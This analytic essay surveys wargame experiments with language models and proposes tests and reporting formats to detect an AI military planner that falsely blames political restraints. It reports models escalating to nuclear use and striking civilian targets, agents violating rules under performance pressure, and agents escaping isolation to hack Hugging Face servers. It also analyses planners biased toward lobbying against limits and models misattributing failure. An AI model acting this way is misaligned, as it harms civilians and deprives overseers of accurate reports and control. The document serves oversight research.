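The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024). Elbaum and Panter later rebuilt it and describe its design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). In each game, one model controlled all eight countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a language model then described the consequences. Games started from calm,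 an invasion or a cyberattack.

Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. All five escalated early, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and their escalation followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive, and it was the only model whose developer had not trained it on human ratings. That comparison suggests that ordinary ratings make models less warlike, but it doesn't show what ratings from military officers would do.

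*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China and found considerable overall agreement. But the models were significantly more aggressive, according to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Few of the later experiments include human players, and those without them can't show whether a model escalates more than people would.

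In a rough comparison of the same kind, the Army strategists chose a milder response to a Chinese cyberattack than their AI system had recommended. Wilcox and Metcalf add that neither the students' proposals nor the system brought up Taiwan, which the exercise materials did not mention. A planner that overlooks a political danger because nobody wrote it down would also struggle to see why a president had set a limit to avoid that danger.

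In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, published a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on foreign policy decisions. According to Elbaum and Panter, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues used 400 scenarios and 66,000 question-and-answer pairs to compare how seven models handled escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each model represented a named country and chose from fixed answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

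The models acted most aggressively when they represented the United States or the United Kingdom. An American planning staff would give its planner the American role, so the staff might get more forceful advice than a neutral test would suggest. But each question presented a separate crisis, so the results don't show how a model would plan under a continuing limit or explain a defeat.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

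Payne, of King's College London, ran a longer and more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

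The players chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. They saw a description of each action but not its position on this scale. Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, whoever held more territory won.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
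|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 2, both through simulated accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 1 |

The win columns leave out the games each model played against itself. The figures for tactical nuclear use may include some threats, because Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a strike with a tactical weapon.

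At least one side reached the tactical level in 95 percent of the games. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model chose, returning its forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9 percent of choices. Threats also worked badly, as the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time after an action at the nuclear level.

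GPT-5.2 often limited itself, so it did not always treat restraint as a cost to be removed. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical level in one of six games. When it played both sides of a dispute over alliances, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling, even though one side was slowly losing territory.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in all eight of its games with a deadline. Partway through one of them, it wrote, "I will not initiate a nuclear spiral when conventional responses remain available," but it later threatened a large-scale nuclear attack and won. It still tried to keep some limits. On the final turn of one game, it chose several tactical nuclear strikes and specified military targets away from population centers, but the game's accident rule turned the strikes into all-out war.

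Payne suggests that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than a ban on it, though he notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the cause. Such a threshold works like a penalty in a planner's score, which deters the planner from crossing a limit until the gain from crossing it is large enough. If a planner treated a president's restraint this way, it might respect the limit through months of stalemate but oppose it when defeat was near, so a test set in a quiet month of the war would miss the change.

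The deadline may not be the whole explanation. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effects. In the instructions for one of those scenarios, the players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action." In another, they were warned that defeat would destroy the country's political system and that they had to consider every option. Because there were only 21 games, Payne also doesn't claim statistical confidence in every result.

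### What Payne's game rewarded

The game's rules favored force. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory ended the game. A threat to destroy cities gained little until one side had reached the level of tactical nuclear use, after which it counted in full. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces, but a player that set a lower limit on escalation than its rival would keep losing territory.

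Under this scoring, a ceiling on escalation put a player at a disadvantage, just as the strike limit did in the worked example of a planner scored on military success. The game had no voters and no third country that might enter the war if a player went too far. The players' instructions also described at length the harm of backing down. In the alliance scenario, for example, partners would defect if the leader looked weak. The models' refusal to make concessions therefore partly reflects the situation Payne gave them.

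The rules can't fully explain the models' behavior, because all three played under the same rules and behaved differently. GPT-5.2 accepted defeat in games that Claude won by escalating. Claude made nuclear threats in most of its games but never chose all-out war. These differences must come from the models, so a military choosing between them would also be choosing how readily its planner escalates.

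Payne's models also had no superior to lobby or blame, because they played heads of government, who set their own limits and could drop them at will. His results are better evidence of how a model would behave in Johnson's position than in Admiral Sharp's. Developers have since replaced these models with newer ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 was already nine months old when Payne published.

### Strikes on civilian targets

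The limits a planner would receive are closer to legal limits than to nuclear strategy. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the game by Rivera and colleagues to measure which targets models choose. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 games, with one model controlling six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on civilian targets, such as hospitals, and five on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as railway stations.

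Llama 3.1 struck at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per game, respectively. Each game involves up to 252 choices (six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns), so even Llama 3.1 chose a civilian target less than 2 percent of the time. But a real force that deliberately bombed one hospital in a two-week war would have committed a grave crime.

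Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on the average of three past attacks. A railway station counted as 30 deaths and a hospital as 210. The strikes that models chose averaged 16.5 expected deaths in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five, and the average rose for all three models.

That trend is a warning for campaign planning, which also involves many successive decisions. A planner that accepts more harm as a war goes on might become less willing to keep a restraint it accepted at the start. But the conflict may have been getting worse, since the other countries were striking too, and Drinkall's averages can't separate a change in the model from a change in its situation.

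He warns that the list of 30 actions may have encouraged violence, because half of them were strikes. He also has no human players for comparison, and all three models are now old. His game gives some support to the worry that models will violate legal limits without anyone ordering them to, but he did not measure what models do when a leader forbids a particular target.

### Missing a rule or breaking it

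*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios drawn from wars since 1945, with country and place names removed. Each scenario contained a problem under the laws of war, such as human shields or a military target beside a protected building. It measured how often a model's plan complied with the law and how often the model identified the legal limits that applied.

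Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92.0 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0 percent. Three large models with downloadable weights complied between 75.6 and 82.2 percent of the time, and three models small enough to run on a laptop complied between 31.0 and 38.5 percent. Compressing the small models to save memory made them comply much less often, with one falling from 31.0 to 7.5 percent. This is a serious problem for any staff that wants to run a planner on portable equipment.

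Models that identified more of the legal limits also obeyed more of them. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because a model failed to notice a limit rather than because it knowingly broke one. They also report that models committed fewer accidental violations when they reasoned explicitly before answering. If they are right, models may obey political restraints more reliably than legal limits, because a president's order not to bomb a port would appear in the planner's instructions and the planner would not have to work it out.

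The evidence for this conclusion is incomplete. A more capable model would probably be better at both identifying legal limits and writing lawful plans, so the two scores would rise together regardless of what caused the violations. A more direct measure is how often a model proposes an action that violates a limit it has already identified.

However, when one side was far stronger, models planned less well and sometimes recommended reckless attacks or early withdrawals. Li and colleagues say that models trying to solve unwinnable problems increasingly ignored legal boundaries. This would be an important result for political restraints, which draw the most criticism when a campaign is going badly. But their main table gives a single compliance figure for each model, so it does not show how much worse compliance became in the hardest scenarios.

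The scores also depend on the judges. GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 graded all the answers, including their own, using checklists that experts in military law wrote. These three came first, second and fourth in compliance. Independent judges would make the ranking more convincing, although the checklists left less room for favoritism and the three may simply be good models.

How often a model refused to answer was a poor guide to how well it complied with the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.1 percent, yet Claude's answers complied more often. The three commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union. Li and colleagues judged the two groups of scenarios equally violent. A planner that refuses some requests may therefore still write unlawful plans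 in response to others.

### Changing the instructions

Elbaum and Panter think warnings about warlike models are overstated. They reran the calm opening of the game by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model whose developer had done little to train it against harmful answers. They changed either the wording of its instructions or its *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and ran each version ten times. The game scores each action from −2 for steps toward peace to 60 for a nuclear attack.

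| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | −8% |
| Request to balance objectives against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Request to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

The request to consider de-escalation added fewer than 50 words to about 1,800, and it eliminated nuclear attacks in the ten games. It worked much better than the summary of research, which gave the model information about escalation but no instructions. In doctrine, too, a passage about restraint might have less effect than an instruction to look for a plan that respects the president's limits.

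The changes reduced escalation but did not prevent it. On the last day, the average score was 11.1 with the original settings, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the request to de-escalate. The experiment used one small model, and developers had already built better ones. Elbaum and Panter chose it as a hard test because they reasoned that better-trained models should be easier to control. That is plausible, but Payne's results with GPT-5.2 suggest that a model restrained in one scenario can behave very differently in another.

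More important for a campaign planner, the game did not measure whether countries achieved their objectives, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge. A country could lower its escalation score by giving up on its aims, and the results would not show it. The experiment therefore can't establish whether a planner would find a better limited campaign or merely a weaker one. To judge the officers' complaint, a researcher would have to measure both the harm avoided and the military result lost.

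If a sentence about de-escalation can halve a score, a sentence about winning decisively might raise it, although Elbaum and Panter did not test one. Staff officers write such sentences all the time, so how an AI planner treats restraints could depend on who wrote its instructions. A test with one set of instructions would then be a poor guide to its behavior with another.

### Rules under pressure to perform

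Outside military settings, researchers have tested whether AI agents break rules to meet a performance target. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Miles Li, Benjamin Fung and colleagues gave 12 models tasks in which following ethical, legal or safety rules made it harder to get a good result. The models' violation rates ranged from 1.3 to 71.4 percent, and nine of the 12 fell between 30 and 50 percent. When the researchers asked about the actions separately, the models often identified them as unethical.

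This is hard to reconcile with the explanation in *WARBENCH* that models mostly break rules because they fail to notice them. The two findings may apply to different situations. The *WARBENCH* scenarios called for a sound plan and had a legal problem hidden in the details, while the other benchmark rewarded a result that the rules obstructed. An AI planner that is scored on military success would be in the second situation whenever a restraint kept it from a higher score. Encouragingly, rates varied widely between models and the lowest was close to zero, so breaking rules under pressure isn't inevitable.

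In a real case in July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported the next month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. Their behavior is a reason to take seriously how an AI campaign planner is scored, although hacking tasks differ greatly from advising a president.

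In both cases, agents broke limits themselves rather than asking someone to lift them. A planner that only writes reports would have to ask. Neither case shows whether agents that break rules would also lobby against them, or whether an agent that obeys a rule would complain about it.

### When a language model is the referee

In many of these experiments, a language model also acted as referee, deciding or describing what the players' actions achieved. In *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Epstein (2026) measured how much such a referee can change a game, using 378 actions from nine games about the Hugging Face attack. The players followed a script and the dice rolls stayed the same, so any change in whether an action succeeded came from the referee.

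Rerunning the referee changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes when it could only adjust a difficulty set by a rulebook, and 14 to 16 percent when it set the difficulty freely. A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. Most of these reversals canceled out, changing the total number of successes by only eight, so the overall success rate doesn't show most of the disagreement.

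One of the exercise's published findings rested on only 15 rulings, and most of the AI referees changed how often that finding appeared. An explanation of a military failure could be just as fragile. A restricted campaign might fail because the referee ruled that one attack on a supply route fell short. The same referee might rule the attack a success in another run, and the restraint would then no longer look like the cause of the failure.

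Epstein measured whether referees agreed, not whether they were right, and he did not test how models plan. His results are most relevant to games like Drinkall's, where a language model described what happened each turn and the countries responded to that description. Payne used fixed rules to decide who gained territory, so his results don't suffer from inconsistent refereeing. But a fixed rule can be wrong in the same way every time, for example by always giving more ground to the side that uses more force.

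### How losing models explained themselves

Payne's games come closest to showing how a model explains a military failure, because the models had to assess their own position and abilities every turn. Their explanations varied. While losing an open-ended game, GPT-5.2 criticized its own forecasting, writing that it could estimate uncertainty but had not turned this into better predictions or a clearer understanding of its opponent. It did not blame its reluctance to use nuclear weapons, which Payne thinks was why it lost.

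Claude gave an explanation much closer to the officers' complaint. In a game against GPT-5.2 that it eventually won, Claude wrote that conventional deterrence had failed and that its opponents had the advantage "because they're willing to accept higher risks than I am." It attributed its trouble to its own restraint, but it had chosen that restraint itself. The explanation may well have been correct, since under Payne's rules the side that escalated further gained territory.

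Payne selected these passages to illustrate each model's style, so they can't show how often a losing model cites restraint as the cause. A model's written reasons also may not have produced its choice. Payne tried to reduce that problem by having the models write their assessments before choosing an action, but in the open-ended games GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did nothing about it.

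None of the military experiments described here compared a model's explanation of a failure with the failure's known cause, or counted how often a model asked a leader for looser limits. Payne's game produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, and he has put his full results online, so researchers could at least count how often a losing model blamed its own restraint, its forecasts or its opponent. They could then compare those explanations with what the game's rules rewarded.

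## How to test a planner and write its reports

Researchers could use simulated wars, where they control the cause of every failure, to measure how often an AI planner falsely blames political restraints. The three tests below are proposals, and the closest existing benchmarks measure something else. For example, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 models with 519 prompts about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Its results indicate whether a model follows such rules, but not whether it would blame them for a defeat.

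### The known-cause test

Researchers would start by building many simulated campaigns that fail, some because of the political restraint and the rest because of bad intelligence, enemy strength or a poor plan. To confirm the cause, they would rerun each campaign many times, fixing one possible cause at a time, and keep the campaigns in which only one fix usually leads to success. The planner would see only the record of the failed campaign and have to name the cause.

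Every test campaign needs a restraint that visibly hampers the forces, including campaigns that fail for other reasons. Otherwise a planner could score well by blaming a restraint whenever the record mentions one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner blames the restraint in 90 of 100 cases where it was the cause and in 40 of 100 cases where it was not. A leader who reads a report blaming a restraint also needs to know how often restraints cause failures. If they cause 20 percent, then 1,000 failures would divide like this:

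| True cause | Failures | Planner blames the restraint | Planner blames something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restraint | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Something else | 800 | 320 | 480 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

The planner blames the restraint for 500 failures and is right about 180 of them, or 36 percent. It is wrong about most of them because failures with other causes are four times as common as failures caused by the restraint. Of the 500 failures it blames on something else, 480, or 96 percent, were not caused by the restraint.

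The test itself would give a higher figure. The restraint causes the failure in half of its cases, so the planner is right in 90 of the 130 cases where it blames the restraint, or 69 percent. Nobody knows what share of failures restraints cause in real wars, so developers should publish how often the planner blames the restraint when it is the cause (90 percent) and when it isn't (40 percent), and work out the result for several shares. If restraints caused only 10 percent of failures, the planner would be right 20 percent of the time when it blamed them.

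If restraints cause 20 percent of failures, the planner would have to wrongly blame them in fewer than 6 of every 100 failures they did not cause, down from 40, to be right 80 percent of the time when it blames them. Researchers would need more than 100 cases of each kind to measure this well, because with 100, the 95 percent confidence interval around a rate of 40 percent runs from about 30 to 50 percent.

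A high rate of false blame could also come from poor analysis rather than a bias against restraints. A planner that guessed at random among the four causes would wrongly blame the restraint in 25 of 100 cases. Researchers should also count how often the planner wrongly blames intelligence, the enemy and the plan. A planner has the officers' bias only if it wrongly blames restraints more often than the other causes.

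### How a planner could pass without finding the cause

Similar tests for other AI systems have had serious flaws. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined three benchmarks that ask a model which step or which agent made a task fail. The builders of one benchmark had inserted a single error into each of 311 runs of a text game. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56 to 59 percent of these runs. A simple word-based classifier that looked at each step separately found it in all 311, so the wording alone was enough to identify the error.

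Inserting the errors had left another clue, because the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step. Small models trained on the correct answers scored at least 99.7 percent. When Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error, those models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

If researchers created an intelligence failure by rewriting one report in a simulated campaign, the planner might identify it from the report's odd style without understanding the war. They could check for this by testing whether a simple program can guess the cause from only part of each record. They should also include failures that arose on their own. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a word-based classifier tied at 50.3 percent overall, but the classifier did better on inserted errors and GPT-4.1 did much better on natural ones.

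Giving partial credit can hide the fact that an answer is useless. On the third benchmark, a strategy of blaming every agent scored about as well as GPT-4.1 under a lenient measure, but it identified exactly the right agents only 1.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for GPT-4.1. A leader would likewise learn nothing from a planner that listed the restraint along with every other possible cause.

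Some failures have several causes, though, and a planner should be able to report that. *CARE* (2026), which describes a way to improve customer-service agents, replays failures while changing the model, its instructions and its tools separately. If the replays can't isolate one cause, it keeps the label "multi-cause" or "unknown." The known-cause test should include cases where those labels are correct.

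Having the planner choose from a list also makes grading easier. If another model has to judge free-text explanations, the researchers should give it fixed rules, run it twice and publish how often it disagrees with itself. Using a panel of judges doesn't make these checks unnecessary. In Epstein's wargame study, the amount of disagreement among the four AI referees didn't predict which rulings were fragile.

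The test's most serious weakness is that the "true cause" is true only in the simulated war. If the simulation leaves out the harm that strikes can do to the military effort, a planner that wrongly blames political restraints will be scored as correct. Researchers should therefore include simulated wars in which force backfires and wars in which it works, and people other than the planner's developers should build some of them.

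### Replacing the ban with bad weather

The substitution test changes only the source of a limit. In one version of a campaign, the president forbids strikes north of a river for six weeks, and in the other, cloud prevents them for the same six weeks. The limit has the same military effect in both versions, and the campaign fails in the same way. The planner explains both failures.

Suppose the planner lists the president's ban as the cause in 60 of 100 cases and the cloud in 35. The 25-point gap must come from how the planner treats political limits, because it can't come from the military effect. The test can't show which rate is right, so the researchers would still need cases with a known cause.

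Testers would have to match the ban and weather versions carefully. An enemy who knows about a ban can move supplies into the protected area, so the enemy in the weather version should have an equally reliable forecast. Testers should also score only the planner's explanation, because it is reasonable for a planner to recommend reviewing a ban but not the weather.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment outside military planning in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*. They showed six models 200 ambiguous failures, such as a timeout that either a slow server or bad code could have caused. Each model judged every failure twice, once as the agent that had done the work and once as an outside reviewer. When two AI agents had worked together, the models changed their answer between the two roles in 26 to 39 percent of cases. In most of those cases,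 the model blamed outside circumstances when it was the agent and blamed the agent when it was the reviewer.

A planner explaining why its own plan failed may therefore be more likely to blame the restraint than a planner reviewing someone else's plan. Researchers could test this by telling the planner, in half the cases, that it wrote the plan. A staff could also have a separate system explain failures.

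In the same experiment, however, when the failure involved a human user and an AI agent, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of 100 cases. A planner built on such a model might blame its own plan when the president's restraint was at fault. But GPT-5.1 had also written the cases, and they had no correct answer, so blaming the agent may not have been an error.

### Training copies on different doctrine

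To find out whether doctrine causes false blame, researchers could train three copies of one model on different military texts, then give each copy the known-cause test. They would train the first on manuals that stress mass and the offensive, and the second on the *Small Wars Manual* and FM 3-24. They would train the third on an equal amount of text about supply and maintenance, to show the effect of military training that includes no lessons about force.

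The study of synthetic documents by Tice and colleagues is a good template for a doctrine test. The added documents had a large effect, though they made up only about 1 percent of the training text. Each full training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. But adding the documents only in the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit, so a doctrine test could start from a partly trained model.

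Two of their findings should affect the design. Training on documents about badly behaved AI systems made models choose misaligned answers more often on questions that resembled the documents, but not on other questions, so the test should include campaigns unlike any in the manuals. After the usual later training, the model trained on these documents misbehaved less than the ordinary one, so researchers should test the copies only after putting them through every stage of training a real planner would get.

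A smaller version would be much cheaper. Most of the experiments in *Alignment midtraining for animals* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on only 2,500 to 5,000 samples. But the paper compares whole training methods, so it can't isolate the effect of how the documents were written. A doctrine test would have the same problem if one set of manuals were longer or clearer than another.

Researchers could start now by comparing EdgeRunner 20B with gpt-oss-20b, the OpenAI model that FitzGerald and colleagues trained further on military text to make it. If EdgeRunner 20B falsely blamed restraints more often than gpt-oss-20b did, the military text would be a likely cause, though the comparison couldn't identify which documents were responsible.

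Researchers should also measure how often each copy correctly blames a restraint. A copy trained on FM 3-24 might falsely blame restraints less often simply because it almost never blames them.

### A report on each restraint

Even a planner that passes these tests could mislead a leader with a badly written report. A fixed format would make it harder to leave things out. For each restraint, the report would give the military disadvantage it creates, what it protects, the chance that the campaign would have failed without it, and the evidence for each figure.

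The planner should measure how much a restraint reduces military effectiveness by comparing the best plan that respects the restraint with the best plan without it. This requires the planner to produce the best permitted plan, which is the item that a planner lobbying against the restraint has most reason to omit.

In an invented case, an air campaign has tried for three months to halve the supplies reaching an enemy army but has cut them by only 30 percent. The president has forbidden strikes on a port where a neighboring power's ships unload.

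| Entry | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Military cost | The best permitted plan would cut supplies by 35 percent. The best plan without the ban would cut them by 45 percent (range 35 to 60) and save about 15 of our soldiers a month (range 0 to 40). | Photographs of ships confirm how much cargo arrives. The other figures come from a simulation that nobody has checked against strikes on a real port. |
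| What it protects | The ban avoids killing the neighbor's sailors, which could bring that country into the war. | The president's order gives this reason. Intelligence analysts put the chance of intervention after a strike at 20 to 45 percent. The planner made no estimate of its own. |
| Chance of failure without it | 70 percent (range 50 to 90) | In 1,000 simulated campaigns that failed as this one did, 700 also failed without the ban. This assumes that the enemy can't move the cargo to smaller ports. |

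A leader could see from this that the ban probably didn't cause the failure but may be causing more soldiers to die. The report doesn't recommend keeping or lifting the ban. The planner could make that recommendation separately, so that the leader can read the estimates without it. Denzel similarly advises staffs to show commanders where each AI-generated framing fails and which tradeoffs they have to decide.

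American intelligence agencies already have rules for this kind of writing. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees those agencies, forbids analysts from shaping assessments to support a policy. It requires them to state the assumptions behind their judgments and consider other explanations. It also gives probability words fixed meanings, so if the report said that the campaign would "likely" have failed without the ban, readers would know this meant a 55 to 80 percent chance.

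The standards also forbid analysts to put a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence. A paper from the National Intelligence University reports that when assessments combined the two, senior officials asked questions that showed they were confused. In the port case, the planner should state in a separate sentence that confidence in the 70 percent figure is low because nobody has validated the simulation.

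The entry on what a restraint protects is the hardest for a planner to complete, because leaders may keep their reasons secret. When they do, the planner should write "not stated," because a reader might take "nothing" or a blank entry to mean that the restraint has no purpose.

### Five changes to the planner

Developers could also change the planner itself. The table compares five ways of doing so.

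| Change | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Score political results | The planner no longer rates every useful restraint as a loss | Developers must put a value on results that leaders seldom define and that may take years to appear |
| Score each period alone | The planner can't gain later from a limit that leaders lift now | Plans that accept early losses for a later advantage score badly |
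| Give no credit for restraints lifted | The planner gains nothing by pressing, however long the war lasts | Developers must estimate how much each lifted restraint helps the score |
| Answer questions about restraints only when asked | The planner can't start a campaign of complaints | Leaders may not know that they need to ask |
| Use a second adviser to argue for the restraint | Leaders hear about the best permitted plan and the risks of lifting the limit | The staff has more to read, and the adviser will defend bad restraints too |

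Scoring a planner on political results corrects its goal. Li and colleagues warn in *WARBENCH* that rewarding only enemy casualties or captured territory risks repeating the errors of past wars of attrition. But scoring political results wouldn't necessarily reduce false blame, because a planner with a better goal could still misexplain a defeat if its model of the war were wrong.

Scoring a planner on one period at a time discourages strategies spread over many periods, though the planner can still misbehave within a period. Farquhar and colleagues argue that misbehavior within a single period is easier to deal with. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the protection may disappear if developers keep retraining the planner on long-term results.

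So that a planner gets no credit for a lifted restraint, developers would estimate how much lifting it should raise the planner's later scores and subtract that amount. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules meant to keep experts truthful even when they have a stake in the decision. A planner's stake may be easier to measure than a human expert's, because it comes from a score that its developers wrote.

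Developers would still have to subtract roughly the right amount. In the earlier two-period example, lifting the limit added 0.18 to the planner's score. Pressing leaders to lift it lowered the score by 0.02 but raised the chance that they would by 30 percentage points. If developers subtracted the full 0.18, the planner would only lose points by pressing. If they subtracted 0.10, it would expect to gain 0.30 × 0.08 = 0.024 from pressing, slightly more than the 0.02 it would lose. If they subtracted 0.30, the planner would lose points whenever leaders lifted the limit, so it would have a reason to defend the limit, however harmful it was.

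A second adviser is the easiest change to try because it needs no retraining, but giving a model an opposing role doesn't reliably improve its judgment. In the actor-and-observer study, Li and colleagues also tested three models on failures with a known cause. When the models considered a failure both as a defensive agent and as a critical reviewer, accuracy rose by between 1 and 8 points in four of six comparisons and fell slightly in the other two. A much smaller model trained to reconcile the two views using the evidence did better than all three. A staff that uses a second adviser should therefore have someone check the disputed facts rather than pick the more convincing argument.

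Developers could also score two forecasters against each other. In the earlier forecasting example, a planner lowered its expected penalty by getting a limit lifted. If its score were the difference between its own penalty and a rival's, lifting the limit would lower both penalties together and the planner would gain nothing. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that this kind of scoring can remove the benefit of steering a decision if the decision-maker follows certain rules for using the forecasts. A president is unlikely to accept such rules in wartime.

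A second adviser, the fixed report format and no credit for lifted restraints are probably the best combination, because none of them requires developers to decide what a war is worth. This is a guess until someone repeats the known-cause test after each change. Researchers should also measure how well the planner's campaigns do, which the game Elbaum and Panter used did not.

### The planner that never complains

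The main objection to this approach is that it could make a planner report too little about restraints. A planner that never mentioned a restraint would never wrongly blame one, and a careless developer might call that a success. But it would also miss every restraint that was getting people killed for no benefit. For example, a president might forbid strikes on a port because of a neighbor's ships, and the ban might stay in force for months after the ships had left.

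Silence is also harder to detect than false blame, because a leader can question a complaint only if it appears in the report. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff defines the problem before planning a solution. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for ten invented crises, and the best model met 62 percent of them. About six in ten failures were omissions, which leave "no wrong sentence to detect." The instructions had named every step of the analysis, so a report format alone won't prevent omissions.

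The models did best on constraints and restraints, passing 72 percent of those items, so they usually stated the limits they had been given. They passed only 49 percent of the items that required combining facts from several documents. Noticing that a ban has outlived its purpose takes this skill, because one document gives the reason for the ban and another shows that the reason no longer applies. Safety filters can also cut off a planner's reports, as Claude Fable 5.1's filter did with every report on one crisis and four of five on another.

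How much a planner's silence matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For the same 1,000 failures, we assume for simplicity that the 200 restraints that caused failures protected nothing. We also assume that missing one of them does 20 units of harm and that reviewing a restraint unnecessarily does 1 or 5. The table compares four planners, including a cautious one that blames the restraint in 50% of cases where it was the cause and 10% of cases where it was not.

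| Planner | Unneeded reviews | Harmful restraints missed | Total cost if a review costs 1 | Total cost if a review costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never complains | 0 | 200 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Cautious | 80 | 100 | 2,080 | 2,400 |
| Original | 320 | 20 | 720 | 2,000 |
| Raises every restraint | 800 | 0 | 800 | 4,000 |

When the cautious planner blames a restraint, it is right 56 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the original. It still does worse here because it misses five times as many harmful restraints. The objection is therefore correct about reviews. When reviews take little effort, blaming too many restraints is better than blaming too few, and developers who tried only to reduce false blame would make the planner less useful.

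Lifting a restraint requires stronger evidence than reviewing it. If lifting a needed restraint does 50 units of harm and keeping a useless one does 20, a leader should lift it only if the chance that it is useless exceeds 50 ÷ 70, or about 71 percent. A complaint that is right 36 percent of the time is therefore a good reason to review a restraint, but not to lift it.

When reviews are easy, checking every restraint takes only slightly more work than relying on the original planner to identify which ones are to blame. This favors routine reporting, in which the planner fills in the format every month for each restraint that limits the campaign, whether the war is going well or badly. The planner couldn't object to restraints only after a defeat, when leaders are most likely to give in, and leaders wouldn't have to know what to ask. The ODNI standards also support routine reporting, since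 under them analysts should give every useful judgment and not avoid hard ones for fear of being wrong.

Officials may stop reading a routine report that says much the same thing every month, and the table shows that raising every restraint is as bad as raising none if each unneeded review carries a penalty of 5 units. A staff could put restraints that lead to many deaths, or whose reason may no longer apply, at the top of the report and keep the rest in an appendix.

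To test whether a planner stays silent about expired restraints, researchers could hide some in simulated campaigns, with the evidence spread over several documents, and count how many it reports. The planner would also have to do well on the known-cause test, so it could not pass by always complaining or staying silent.

A planner can estimate how many people will die because of a restraint, but it often can't establish that they will die "for nothing." The president may have a secret promise from the neighboring power or know of negotiations that the planner's documents don't mention. The planner can still report the estimated deaths, state that it has found no current reason for the restraint, and ask whether one exists.
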